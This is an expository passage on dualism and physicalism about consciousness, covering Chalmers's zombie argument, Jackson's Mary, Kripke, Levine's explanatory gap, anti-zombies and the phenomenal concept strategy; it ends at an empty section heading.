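# Conceptual and ontological dualism about consciousness

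## Two ways of thinking about experience, and what dualism adds

Dualism about consciousness is the view that conscious experience is something over and above the physical processes that accompany it. Its chief rival is physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is either physical or follows necessarily from the physical. As David Papineau notes in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, nearly everyone who now works on consciousness accepts that people have a special way of thinking about their own experiences. Dualists and most physicalists disagree about whether this way of thinking refers to a non-physical property or to a physical one that people can also think about in other terms.

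### One pain, two conceptions

A person with a trapped nerve knows the pain by how it feels, perhaps sharp and somewhere behind the left shoulder blade. A neurologist can study the same episode without feeling anything, and might find that certain nociceptive-specific neurons, which respond to damaging stimuli, are firing. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, uses the firing of such neurons as a stand-in for whatever a pain turns out to be in the brain. Other writers use "C-fibre firing" in the same way, and the philosophical questions don't depend on which cells are the right ones.

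Someone who thinks of a pain in terms of how it feels to the one who has it is using a first-person conception. Someone who thinks of it in terms of what any observer could find out is using a third-person conception. This covers the pain's typical causes and effects as well as the neurons involved. Damage to the body tends to cause pain, and pain tends to make the sufferer pull away, wince and complain. In *The Conscious Mind*, the best-known recent defence of dualism, David Chalmers (1996) distinguishes a "phenomenal" concept of mind, which defines a mental state by how it feels, from a "psychological" one, which defines it by its role in producing behaviour. His clearest example of a word that expresses both concepts is "pain". People speak of a pain that lasted all day even if they did not notice it for hours, which suggests the psychological concept, but they would hesitate to say that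 a creature with no feelings was really in pain. Chalmers thinks it pointless to rule on which meaning is the true one. Everyday speech has had no reason to separate them, because the feeling and the role usually occur together.

The way people describe feelings gives a reason to doubt that the first-person conception is separate from the third-person one. Almost all the words for how things feel are borrowed from the outside world, as in the smell of freshly baked bread, a burning pain, or a green sensation (the sort people have when they look at grass). Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 tried to analyse mental concepts in terms of behaviour, observed that there are no "neat" sensation words. If people can pick out a feeling only by its usual causes and effects, perhaps talk of the feeling just is talk of those causes and effects. Chalmers answers with a comparison. One can roughly define a Rolls-Royce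 icon as the kind of icon found on Rolls-Royce cars, but being such an icon is not being a car. Similarly, a green sensation is the *kind of experience* that usually goes with looking at grass, and the word "experience" still needs an analysis. This seems right, but it shows only that borrowed vocabulary is not enough to reduce the first-person conception to the third-person one. Someone might yet supply a functional analysis of "experience" itself, and Chalmers grants that such an analysis would also cover the particular sensations.

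The two conceptions also differ in who can apply them directly. Any number of observers can measure the firing of a neuron, but only one person feels the pain. In *Dualism*, the philosopher Brie Gertler gives the example of a scientist who uses a brain scanner to detect a tickle in someone else. The scanner can do this only because somebody once reported a tickle while a certain pattern of brain activity was occurring. Dualists add that the scientist would not understand *what* the scanner had detected without having felt a tickle, whereas people can understand photosynthesis or the motion of planets without undergoing either. Most physicalists resist this, or accept only that people who have never had a tickle cannot think about it in some of the ways that others can. Either way, the point concerns how people come to know about experience, and Gertler notes that it does not by itself settle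 what experience is.

### Concepts, properties and common salt

A concept is a way of thinking about something, and thoughts are made up of concepts. A property is a feature that things have whether or not anyone thinks about it. Concepts and properties need not match one to one, though they are easy to confuse because we use the same word for both.

Papineau uses the example of common salt. The everyday concept of salt is of a white, crystalline, granular stuff with a distinctive taste, which dissolves in water and occurs in the oceans. The chemist's concept of NaCl is of a compound of sodium and chlorine. A person could be fully competent with both concepts without knowing that they refer to the same stuff, and reflecting on the meaning of "salt" would not reveal it. In the nineteenth century, scientists found that NaCl was present wherever salt was, and vice versa, and that the two shared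 some of their causes and effects. They concluded that salt and NaCl were one substance, rather than two that always occurred together. People still use both concepts.

Two concepts can pick out one property, just as they can pick out one substance, such as salt. In the standard example, philosophers usually count heat and molecular kinetic energy as one property under two concepts, although *Properties, Concepts and Empirical Identity* concludes that the usual way of counting properties and concepts hides complications.

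The phenomenal property of the pain is what it is like to have it, and a phenomenal concept picks out an experience by how it feels. The neurologist has another concept, of a certain kind of neural firing. These might be two concepts of one property, and the evidence might come to look much as it did with salt. Suppose that pains occur whenever the nociceptive-specific neurons fire, and only then. Papineau adds that if pain were the firing, that would also explain other things people know about pain, such as why trapped nerves cause it and aspirin blocks it. One might then conclude that pain is the firing, reasoning roughly as the chemists did.

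The everyday concept of salt comes with a description, so someone who knew the complete physics of the world could in principle work out which stuff is white, crystalline and soluble, and conclude that salt is NaCl. On the usual view, the phenomenal concept of pain comes with no such description. We think of pain through the feeling, not as "whatever does such-and-such", so there is no description to match with the physics. Most of the later argument depends on this difference. Papineau, a physicalist, accepts that the concept of pain lacks a description but doubts that the contrast with salt is as great as it looks. The chemists who identified salt did not derive its identity from physics, because the sub-atomic theory they would have needed was more than a century away. That is a fair point about the history, but it leaves open what an ideal reasoner could have derived, which is the question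 dualists care about.

Conceptual duality is the thesis that phenomenal concepts cannot be analysed into physical, functional or behavioural ones. Much of the literature calls it "conceptual dualism", which is unfortunate, since many of its supporters are physicalists. In Papineau's version, from *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, it is always informative to learn that a given experience consists in some physical property or plays some causal role, because no one could work this out from the concepts alone.

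Conceptual duality is a stronger claim than that psychology needs its own vocabulary, since meteorology needs one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* uses hurricanes to illustrate "predicate dualism", a duality in the vocabulary only. Each hurricane is nothing but a mass of atoms behaving in a certain way, but hurricanes differ in their detailed make-up, so no single description in the language of physics can replace the word "hurricane". Even so, someone who knew where every molecule over the Caribbean was heading could presumably work out that there was a hurricane, because hurricanes are defined by how they behave. According to conceptual duality, nobody could work out in this way, from the neurons alone, that someone was in pain.

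### A priori knowledge, necessity and possibility

The discussion so far has relied on working things out from concepts alone. Philosophers call such knowledge *a priori*, meaning that its justification does not depend on experience of how the world happens to be. For example, we can know that red things are coloured without inspecting any. Knowledge that does depend on such evidence, such as the knowledge that salt is NaCl, is *a posteriori*.

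Necessity and possibility concern how things could have been, not how anyone finds out. Something is metaphysically possible if it could have been the case, perhaps under different laws of nature, and metaphysically necessary if it could not have failed to be the case under any laws. Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that everything could have been. Being red *necessitates* being coloured, because in every possible world whatever is red is coloured. Letting go of a cup does not necessitate its falling in this sense, because it falls as a result of the law of gravity, and there could have been a world without that law.

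The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a truth can be necessary without being a priori, and physicalists have relied on this ever since. One example is "water is H2O". It is not a priori, because one can coherently suppose that the clear liquid in the oceans will turn out to be some other compound, XYZ, and only chemistry can rule that out. But if water is in fact H2O, then a world with XYZ in its oceans is a world whose oceans contain something other than water, not a world where water is XYZ. So water could not have been anything but H2O, even though people needed evidence to find that out.

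*Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2003) uses two relations to mark the distinction. Let *P* be all the microphysical truths about the universe taken together, and let *Q* be some truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain. *P* implies *Q*, in this usage, if a perfect reasoner could know a priori that if *P* then *Q*. *P* necessitates *Q* if it is metaphysically impossible for *P* to hold without *Q*. Almost everyone agrees that physicalism requires necessitation, but physicalists disagree about whether it also requires implication.

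### What dualism claims

Conceptual duality is a thesis about how we think about experience, while ontological dualism holds that phenomenal properties, or minds, exist over and above the physical.

Ontological dualism comes in two main forms. Substance dualism is the view that the mind is itself an immaterial thing. René Descartes, who held this view in the seventeenth century, thought that matter is essentially extended in space and that a mind is essentially a thing that thinks. Property dualism allows that there may be only human beings and their brains, made of ordinary matter, but holds that some of them have nonphysical properties, such as the painfulness of a pain. Gertler points out that dualism once drew much of its appeal from theology, which had to explain how a soul could outlive its body. Most present-day philosophical arguments for dualism are not meant to explain this, and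 are arguments for nonphysical properties rather than souls. Their proponents generally regard consciousness as a product of evolution and a part of nature, and expect science to study it.

Physicalism has to deny both forms. It is usually taken to require that the physical facts fix all the others. David Lewis illustrated this with a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical, but its symmetry is nothing besides the pattern of the dots, and no two pictures could differ in symmetry without differing in at least one dot. Likewise, if physicalism is true, no world could be physically exactly like this one and differ in who is in pain. Requiring everything to be identical with some object or property in physics would be too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) gives the example of the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which is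 not plausibly identical with any physical object, though no one thinks its existence refutes physicalism.

The word "physical" also needs defining. If it means whatever is in today's physics, physicalism is very likely false, because today's physics is incomplete. If it means whatever will be in the final theory of everything, consciousness might count as physical simply because the theory included it. Gertler, drawing on work by Chalmers, avoids both problems by focusing on the *form* of explanation in physical science, without specifying which particles exist. Physical science explains things by structure and dynamics.

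Gertler gives the example of lukewarm water, which takes the shape of the glass it is poured into, while an ice cube keeps its own shape. Chemists explain the difference by describing the structure and dynamics of H2O molecules. The structure is what the molecules consist of and how they are arranged. Each has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, with electric charge spread unevenly across them. The dynamics is how the molecules act on one another and change. Forces arising from the uneven charge bind them together, and the bonds hold more tightly in the cold. Together with the corresponding facts about the glass, this description leaves nothing more to explain, because one can see that such molecules *must* behave in these ways at those temperatures. Gertler quotes the philosopher Torin Alter, who characterizes structural-dynamic descriptions in general by what they may contain: logic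 and mathematics, space and time, laws and causes. Even if physics replaces its particles with vibrating strings, or with something nobody has yet imagined, its description could still be of this kind.

Gertler states the thesis as follows: "Conscious experience is neither constituted nor necessitated by structural-dynamic phenomena." This means that an experience does not consist in structural-dynamic phenomena, and that those phenomena could all have been just as they are while the experience was different or absent.

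The thesis allows for structure and change within experience. When someone looks at a blue mug of steaming coffee, the experience itself contains pale wisps shifting above a still patch of blue. Pains, too, may have causes in the brain and may make people say "ouch". But the dualist claims that all of this leaves out how the blue looks and how the pain feels.

The thesis also allows laws of nature to connect experience with the brain. Gertler asks us to suppose that ghosts exist, and that lighting candles and reciting certain words at a séance reliably summons them. A law would then connect the candles with the ghosts, but it wouldn't make the ghosts physical. A property dualist can think of brains and pains in the same way: under the actual laws, a certain kind of neural firing always comes with a certain feeling, but the laws might have been different.

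No definition in this area fits every view, and Gertler does not claim that hers does. Her formulation excludes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls necessitation dualism, the view that mental facts are distinct from physical facts but necessitated by them. Some philosophers think this view is incoherent because it requires a necessary connection between wholly distinct things, but the principle that there can be no such connections is disputed. Gertler's formulation is good enough for the arguments that matter most here, because they aim to show that physical facts do not necessitate mental facts.

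### Three ways to combine the two theses

Conceptual duality and ontological dualism are separate theses, and the main positions differ in which of them they include.

| Position | Conceptual duality? | Ontological dualism? | Account of a pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic functionalism | No | No | "Pain" means, roughly, the state that damage tends to cause and that tends to cause avoidance. Whatever state plays that role is pain. |
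| A posteriori physicalism | Yes | No | The feeling is a physical or functional state, but only evidence can show this. |
| Property dualism | Yes | Yes | The feeling is a further property. A law of nature connects it with the brain state. |

The table has no row for ontological dualism without conceptual duality, and it is hard to see how that position could work. If "pain" just meant a state with a certain causal role, anyone who knew that a physical state played the role would know a priori that there was pain, and there would be no extra property for the dualist to posit.

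Lewis and another philosopher, David Armstrong, developed analytic functionalism in the 1960s as an account of all mental concepts, including sensations. It works well for learning, because asking whether an animal has learned something is more or less asking whether its behaviour has adapted. Chalmers objects that it fails for experience. He argues that asking whether someone is having a colour sensation is different from asking whether they are processing light in a certain way, and that if the questions were the same, it would be unclear why the mind–body problem had ever bothered anyone. Defenders reply that people once felt the same about life, and that the sense of something extra faded once biologists explained growth, metabolism and reproduction. But as Chalmers says, vitalists, who believed in a special life force, mostly doubted that mere mechanism could perform those functions.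 Few of them thought that anything besides the functions needed explaining, which weakens the analogy. Analytic functionalists are now a minority even among physicalists.

Most physicalists prefer the middle row. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, calls them type-B materialists and describes their view as conceptual dualism with ontological monism, the denial that there are two kinds of thing. They hope to treat the identity of pain and neural firing much as Kripke treated that of water and H2O, as necessary but not knowable a priori. Dual-aspect views, which take the mental and the physical to be two sides of one reality, do not fit neatly into any row.

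A posteriori physicalists and property dualists can agree about every observation. Suppose neuroscientists found a perfect match between some kind of neural firing and pain in every person and animal they could test. The physicalist would say that the pain is the firing, and the dualist would say that a law connects the two. Gertler remarks that observation can show that something is possible, since anyone who sees a cat on a mat knows that cats can be on mats. But observation alone cannot show that something could not have been otherwise, which is what the physicalist has to maintain about pain and the brain. The physicalist therefore needs some reason to prefer an identity to a law, and the dualist needs a reason to think that the firing could have occurred without the pain. Dualists usually look for that reason in our concepts of the two. This explains the interest in zombies, imagined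 physical duplicates of people who feel nothing, and in Mary, an imagined scientist who knows all the physics of colour vision but has never seen red.

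## Arguments from a difference in concepts to a difference in reality

The main arguments for dualism need a further step to get from a difference in concepts to a conclusion about what exists. Each begins with a premise about concepts, knowledge or explanation, usually that the complete physical truth *P* does not imply some truth *Q* about experience. Each then relies on a principle that *P* does not necessitate anything it does not imply. Physicalism requires *P* to necessitate every truth about experience, so if both the premise and the principle are true, physicalism is false.

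Gertler describes the principle as the assumption that there are no brute necessities. A brute necessity would be a connection that holds in every possible world, though even a perfect reasoner could not see why it must. According to Gertler, a posteriori physicalists have to accept that the connection between the brain and experience is a brute necessity.

### Mary and the missing knowledge

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from lectures on a black-and-white television. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, along with all the causal and functional facts that follow from it. She knows, for example, which wavelengths of light from a clear sky reach the retina,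 and how this leads someone to say that the sky is blue. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already had all the physical information, he concluded that there must be more to know than that.

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, explained why this should trouble a physicalist. Physicalism is the view that the world is entirely physical, which is stronger than the uncontroversial view that it is largely physical. If physicalism is true, someone with complete physical knowledge should have complete knowledge.

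As it stands, this argument skips a step. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, points out that "physical fact" has two meanings. Narrowly physical facts are those of physics, or perhaps of physics, chemistry and biology. Broadly physical facts also include whatever the narrow ones necessitate. Mary knows all the narrowly physical facts, but a physicalist only has to hold that facts about experience are broadly physical, and we can't assume that Mary knows all of those. Chalmers repairs the argument by making Mary a perfect reasoner, who can deduce anything that the narrowly physical facts imply. If she still doesn't know what it is like to see red, then those facts do not imply it. To reach dualism, the argument also needs the premise that the narrowly physical facts necessitate only what they imply.

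Many physicalists reject that further premise. They say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, as Lois Lane might if she learned that Clark Kent can fly when she already knew that Superman can. Dualists answer that Lois also learns a new fact, such as that someone who works for the *Daily Planet* can fly. Chalmers suggests that, in general, anyone who gains knowledge they could not have deduced from what they already knew also learns some new fact, except when the knowledge is of the kind people express with words like "I" and "now". This principle is appealing and needs no technical apparatus, but a physicalist who thinks that experience is a special case will not grant it, and Chalmers regards it as roughly as strong as the principle behind the zombie argument.

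### Heat, pain and the explanatory gap

Kripke held that if heat is identical to the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else. Yet it seems that heat might have turned out to be something else. Kripke's explanation is that we imagine a world where something other than moving molecules causes the sensations by which we detect heat, and we wrongly describe it as a world where heat is not molecular motion. We can make this mistake because being hot is different from feeling hot.

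"Pain is the firing of C-fibres" also seems as if it might have been false. But we can't explain this in the same way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. If we imagine people who feel pain while no C-fibres fire, we are imagining people in pain, not people in some other state that they mistake for pain. Kripke concluded that pain really could occur without the firing, and that the two are therefore not identical.

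The philosopher Joseph Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, reports an early reply that physicalists don't have to identify pain with C-fibre firing. Pain might be a functional state that many different physical systems could be in, in which case there could be pain without C-fibres even if physicalism is true. However, it seems just as easy to imagine creatures with the right functional organisation but the wrong feelings, or none, so the functional account faces the same problem.

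Chalmers, who agrees with Kripke's conclusion, raises a more awkward objection. Suppose someone gives the name "Bill" to whatever colour quality is now at the centre of their visual field. Bill is in fact a certain blueness, but they can't know this from the name alone, so they can conceive of Bill's being some other quality. Kripke explains the appearance that a true identity could be false by looking for a person whose situation seems the same from the inside, but for whom the identity is false. There can be no such person here, because anyone in that situation also has blueness at the centre of their visual field. "Bill is blueness" is still true, so a physicalist could say that "pain is C-fibre firing" is a similar case. Chalmers thinks one can save the argument only by giving up Kripke's method of explaining such appearances.

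Levine drew a more modest lesson from Kripke's examples. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), he presented the contrast between heat and pain as an epistemological argument, about what people can explain. Someone who knows how moving molecules behave can see why molecular motion does what heat does. The firing of C-fibres may similarly explain what pain does, such as making people pull their hands away. But it does not explain "why pain should feel the way it does", in words that Polger and Sufka quote from Levine, and this shortfall is called the explanatory gap. Nothing about the firing seems to suit it to that feeling rather than to some other.

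The gap does not by itself amount to dualism. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, lists Levine among the physicalists. Chalmers notes that others do infer dualism from the gap, on the grounds that consciousness cannot be a physical process if physical processes can't explain it. That would follow if a perfect reasoner could explain every physical process in physical terms, but a physicalist who believes in the gap denies this.

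### The property dualism argument

J. J. C. Smart, an early defender of the view that sensations are brain processes, attributed another objection to Max Black, and Stephen White has since developed it. It is directed at physicalists who think that pain could turn out to be neural firing just as the morning star turned out to be the evening star. People could fail to know that these were the same planet because they picked it out by two different properties, its visibility in the morning and its visibility in the evening. If all informative identities work like this, and it is informative to learn that pain is a certain neural firing, then when we think of the firing as pain, we must pick it out by some property other than the ones neuroscientists use, and the obvious candidate is how it feels.

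So even if pain *is* the firing, we would recognise it by a further property, its feel. The physicalist may say that this property is physical too, but that would be another informative identity, and the same argument would apply to it.

The argument depends on the principle that whenever an identity is not a priori, its two terms pick out their object by different properties. Chalmers notes that this can't be quite right, because "I am David Chalmers" is not a priori, yet it is hard to find any property by which "I" picks him out. Ned Block replies more generally that two concepts can present a thing to the mind differently without relying on different properties of the thing. If so, the difference between thinking of pain as a feeling and thinking of it as neural firing might be entirely in the thinker. To rule this out, a dualist needs a reason to think that differences in how we conceive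 of things always correspond to differences in how things could be, which the zombie argument is meant to supply.

### The zombie argument, line by line

Chalmers states the basic argument in four lines, which come to this:

1. *P* and not-*Q* is conceivable.
2. If *P* and not-*Q* is conceivable, then it is metaphysically possible.
3. If *P* and not-*Q* is metaphysically possible, then physicalism is false.
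4. So physicalism is false.

If *Q* is the truth that someone is conscious, then a world in which *P* holds and *Q* does not is a zombie world. It has the same particles as ours in the same places, and people in it talk and wince as they do here, but nobody feels anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people, if any, think zombies actually exist. The argument needs only that they could have existed, and a much smaller difference would also be enough. If *Q* is the truth that a particular person is seeing a particular shade in the background, the argument needs only that a physical duplicate of that person could have seen a very slightly different shade for a moment.

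Premise 3 is the least controversial, because physicalism requires *P* to necessitate *Q*. But physicalists can allow for worlds with our physics and something extra, such as ghosts with feelings of their own, so *Q* must be a claim that some experience is present, not that one is absent.

Premises 1 and 2 depend on what "conceivable" means. Chalmers uses *ideal* conceivability, on which a claim is conceivable if perfect reasoning would not rule it out, because a person can fail to see a contradiction in something impossible. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Someone who knows of no proof either way can't rule out the conjecture or its denial, yet one of the two is impossible.

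Ideal conceivability comes in two forms. A claim is negatively conceivable if a priori reasoning can't rule it out. It is positively conceivable if one can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true, and could keep filling in the details without reaching a contradiction. Suppose there were a mathematical truth that not even a perfect reasoner could know. Its denial would be negatively conceivable, because no reasoning could rule it out, but not positively conceivable, because nobody could imagine a situation in which the denial was true. Such a truth would be a counterexample to the claim that negative conceivability entails possibility, but not to the claim that positive conceivability does. Chalmers therefore thinks that the positive version of the zombie argument has the safer second premise. Its first premise is more demanding, though, since one has to be able to imagine the zombie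 world and not merely fail to refute it.

### Water, H2O and two-dimensional semantics

Premise 2 is an instance of the conceivability principle, that whatever is ideally conceivable is metaphysically possible. "Water is not H2O" looks like a counterexample, since it is conceivable but, as Kripke argued, impossible. Chalmers's answer relies on two-dimensional semantics, a theory on which we can evaluate a sentence at a possible world in two ways.

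We can consider the world with XYZ in its seas *as actual*, meaning as a hypothesis about how our own world might turn out. If chemists discovered that our rivers and seas had contained XYZ all along, we should conclude that water is not H2O, so "Water is not H2O" is true in the XYZ world considered as actual. We can also consider the same world *as counterfactual*, holding fixed that the stuff in our seas is H2O and asking what would have been the case if things had gone differently. The XYZ world then has no water in its seas, only something that resembles it, and "Water is not H2O" is false there.

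A sentence's primary intension is the pattern of its truth and falsity across worlds considered as actual, and its secondary intension is the pattern across worlds considered as counterfactual. When someone conceives that water is not H2O, what they conceive corresponds to a real possibility, the XYZ world. They go wrong only if they describe it as a world where water itself is XYZ. Chalmers says the same about heat and the other standard examples. He therefore restates the conceivability principle as the claim that if a sentence is ideally conceivable, its *primary* intension is true at some possible world. Examples like water are not counterexamples to this version, since the XYZ world is such a world.

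However, the restated principle delivers only a world that makes "*P* and not-*Q*" true when considered as actual. Physicalism is a claim about what could have been the case, so the secondary intension is the one that matters. This difference would not matter if *P* and *Q* each had the same primary and secondary intension. Chalmers thinks *Q* does, for the reason Kripke gave about pain: whatever feels like consciousness is consciousness, whereas something could seem to be water without being water. Robert Schroer has given an argument against this claim about phenomenal concepts. Chalmers believes the zombie argument would survive even if the claim were false, because a physical duplicate of our world would then lack the property by which we pick out experiences. That is close to the conclusion of the property dualism argument, and it would still be a problem for physicalism.

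*P* is more of a problem. Physics describes mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration. The world we conceive of may contain something else that does what mass does, which Chalmers calls "schmass". Such a world would share the structure of our physics but not the underlying nature of our matter, and that nature might necessitate consciousness. The view that it does is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. Chalmers accepts that the argument cannot exclude this view, and he concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

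These methods don't support an immaterial soul either. In one version of Descartes's argument, a person can conceive of not being their body, so they are not their body. But if the person is in fact a body, they have conceived of a way things might have turned out, in the sense that water might have turned out to be XYZ. It doesn't follow that this body could have been something else. Chalmers sees no straightforward way to repair the argument.

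### What conceptual duality contributes

On its own, conceptual duality entails that nobody can show that pain is a neural firing just by analysing the concept of pain. This falls short of premise 1, because there might be another a priori route from *P* to *Q*. Mary may fail to deduce what it is like to see red only because, inside her room, she doesn't have the concept of that experience. Chalmers replies that even when she has the concept, she cannot always deduce what other people's experiences are like. He also argues that any a priori route would need a link between physical and phenomenal concepts. Physical concepts are all concepts of structure and dynamics, and the only remotely plausible way to link the two is to treat phenomenal concepts as functional, which conceptual duality rules out. If this is right, conceptual duality provides most of what the dualist needs for premise 1.

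Conceptual duality does not support premise 2. An argument from conceptual duality to ontological dualism also needs the conceivability principle and a reason to set Russellian monism aside. A posteriori physicalists accept the first premise but reject the second.

### Are zombies conceivable?

Analytic functionalists reject the first premise. A zombie has states with the same causes and effects as ours, so by their definition of "pain" it is in pain, and describing it as feeling nothing is contradictory. Anyone who accepts conceptual duality will reject that definition.

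Lewis's ability hypothesis offers another way to resist the argument in Mary's case. It holds that on leaving the room she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine and recognise red, rather than knowledge of a fact. Similarly, someone might read everything about cycling and still have to learn to ride. Mary surely does gain such abilities, but she also seems to gain a thought that could be true or false. She might wonder whether seeing red is like *this* for her neighbour, and she could be wrong about it. The ability hypothesis would have to explain what she is wondering about, if there is no fact about what seeing red is like beyond those she already knew.

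Jackson eventually gave up the knowledge argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he maintains that one could in principle deduce the redness of our experiences from enough physical information about our world, even though it seems that one could not. He compares this with motion. On one theory, for a thing to move is just for it to be at different places at different times. Whether one can deduce facts about motion from facts about position depends on whether this is the best candidate for motion in our world, which is an empirical question. Jackson thinks that experience is deducible in some worlds, including ours, but not in others. Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, counts Jackson's later work among the views that analyse phenomenal concepts in functional or representational terms. If so, the comparison with motion supports his view only if some such analysis is correct,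 and a defender of conceptual duality will say that none is.

David Braddon-Mitchell similarly suggests that the word "consciousness" refers to a non-physical property if there is a suitable one, and otherwise to a physical one. In support, he argues that if an oracle told us that the world was purely physical, we would conclude that our feelings were physical, not that we had never felt anything. Chalmers agrees that we would react this way but, following Alter, explains it differently. He says that people are more certain that they are conscious than they are of any philosophical theory, and that this certainty comes from having experiences rather than from the meaning of a word.

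Another worry is that we may not be conceiving of what we think we are. The Brains Blog's *Can we really imagine zombies?* quotes Alex Carruth, who compares the zombie to an exact duplicate of a mechanical clock. We can easily picture the duplicate and tell ourselves that its hands run backwards. But a clock with the same springs and gears in the same arrangement would run forwards, so we haven't conceived of an exact duplicate. Similarly, picturing a human body and adding that it is not conscious falls far short of conceiving of every particle in it.

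This is a fair warning, although the two cases differ in one respect. The movement of a clock's hands is a matter of structure and dynamics, so the gears determine it. Gertler explains that, for the dualist, the feel of a tickle is not a matter of structure and dynamics, so the details of the physics make no difference. She adds that our ignorance of the final physics makes the thought experiments less certain, but should also make us less confident that a structural and dynamic theory could explain everything.

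John Perry objects that people can conceive of zombies only if they already assume that experience has no physical effects. If pain makes people wince, taking away the pain should change what happens physically. Chalmers answers that one can conceive of the same physical events happening with causal gaps where the pain used to be. Many a posteriori physicalists find zombies conceivable while believing that pain makes people wince, so conceiving of zombies can't require Perry's assumption.

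### Could experience be an exception to the principle?

Most physicalists grant premise 1 and object to premise 2. They must say that "if *P*, then *Q*" is not a priori but holds in every possible world, whether one considers the world as actual or as counterfactual. Chalmers calls such a truth a *strong necessity*. "Water is H2O" is not a strong necessity, because it is false in the XYZ world considered as actual. A physicalist who says that pain and neural firing are just like water and H2O has therefore not yet answered the argument.

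The other candidates for strong necessities are all disputed. Some theists think that God exists in every possible world, though no one can know this a priori. Some philosophers think that the laws of nature could not have been different, although we can learn what they are only by observation. Chalmers rejects both views and points out that they would not help the physicalist much. If God existed necessarily, then the physical facts would necessitate God's existence, but this would not make God physical. Similarly, a necessary law connecting neurons with pain might connect two quite different things.

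Chalmers's positive argument for the conceivability principle starts from the purpose of possible worlds, which philosophers use to analyse what people believe, how they reason, and what they mean when they talk about how things might have been. When a scientist compares several hypotheses about the laws of nature, for example, we need a world for each coherent hypothesis to describe her reasoning, even if it turns out that the laws could not really have been different. Chalmers argues that once we have all these worlds, a second, smaller set of "really" possible worlds would explain nothing further. If there were such a set, he argues, it might contain only one world or some arbitrary number of them, and it would be a mystery why conceiving of something should ever be a guide to what the set contains.

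The argument shows that denying the principle has drawbacks. But we might need a world for every coherent hypothesis to describe how people think, even if some of those worlds are not ways things could have been. A physicalist who has other reasons to identify pain with a neural state can treat them as reasons to believe that only some of these worlds are possible. Chalmers accepts that such reasons provide some support, but he does not think they are enough without an independent account of this kind of possibility. Many physicalists add that experience is an exception to the principle because phenomenal concepts are special.

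### Anti-zombies

Frankish instead uses the conceivability principle to argue for physicalism. An anti-zombie is a physical duplicate of a person, with exactly the same experiences, in a world that duplicates ours physically and contains nothing non-physical. Anti-zombies seem no less coherent than zombies, and if they are conceivable, the principle implies that they are possible. In the anti-zombie world, the physical facts necessitate consciousness. Our world has the same physical facts, so Frankish concludes that they necessitate consciousness here too and that physicalism is true.

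The zombie and anti-zombie arguments can't both be sound. In the world that matches ours physically and contains nothing else, the inhabitants are either conscious or not. If they are conscious, they are anti-zombies, and zombies are impossible. If they are not, they are zombies, and anti-zombies are impossible. So a dualist who relies on the conceivability principle has to show both that zombies are conceivable and that anti-zombies are not. Frankish thinks the principle is at fault.

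Balog makes a similar point by asking what else would follow if the zombie argument were sound. Its premises are supposed to be a priori, except for the premise that someone is conscious, so one could know a priori that if the world is purely physical, nobody in it feels anything. Balog finds no contradiction in the idea that every phenomenal property is identical with some physical or functional one. Zombies are conceivable because phenomenal concepts pick out experiences directly, without describing them in physical terms, but these concepts don't describe experiences as non-physical either.

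Chalmers had already replied to an earlier argument of this sort, which starts from the claim that physicalism is conceivably true. He holds that the conceivability principle is a priori, so if zombies are ideally conceivable, it follows a priori that they are possible and that physicalism is false. A perfect reasoner would then find physicalism inconceivable. Sepetyi (2019) defends and develops this reply in *Why Phenomenal Zombies Are Conceivable Whereas Anti-Zombies Are not*. Frankish objects that one can equally well start from anti-zombies and conclude that zombies are not ideally conceivable. Many people do find it harder to imagine that a feeling is a brain state than that it is not. It is also harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, though a priori reasoning rules out neither possibility.

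According to Frankish, the dualist needs a reason, independent of the conceivability of zombies, to think that anti-zombies are inconceivable. This reason also must not be enough to refute physicalism by itself, because then the zombie argument would be redundant.

Cutter, in *The Inconceivability Argument*, offers one possible reason. He argues that we can't positively conceive of someone having a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of the movements of colourless atoms that feel nothing. He adds the premise that what is inconceivable in this way is probably false, which gives him an argument against physicalism that doesn't use zombies. Without that second premise, his observation does not refute physicalism, and it might then be what Frankish asks for. If we can positively conceive of zombies but not of anti-zombies, the positive version of the conceivability principle supports only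 the dualist.

Frankish maintains that we can positively conceive of anti-zombies. We can imagine, for example, that a phenomenal concept refers to whatever brain state regularly causes people to apply it, and he thinks the difference between phenomenal and physical concepts explains why the idea meets so much resistance. Balog does not try to settle whether purely physical minds are positively conceivable. Balog concludes that each side can consistently reject the other's starting point, and suggests that both may be right. If we can't see how moving atoms could add up to an experience of pink, the reason may be what the experience is, or only the concept we use to think about it. Deciding between these explanations requires an account of how phenomenal concepts work.

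## How two concepts could pick out one property

A posteriori physicalists hold that pain is a physical state, even though no amount of physical information implies that anyone is in pain. Many defend this view by arguing that the gap comes from the concepts people use to think about experience. They say that purely physical creatures with concepts of the right kind would also find zombies conceivable, so our ability to conceive of zombies is poor evidence that zombies are possible. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar named this approach the phenomenal concept strategy.

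A physicalist who holds that a phenomenal concept and a physical concept pick out one property has to explain how the phenomenal concept comes to refer to a physical state, and why nobody could work out from a physical description that the concept applies. Several rival accounts can explain the second point, so the choice between them depends largely on how well they explain other features of our thinking about experience. Balog (2009) lists several of these features in *Phenomenal Concepts*. For example, it seems that someone who attends to a pain and judges that they are feeling it can't be wrong, and that people normally have to undergo an experience before they can think about it using a phenomenal concept.

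### Recognising and pointing

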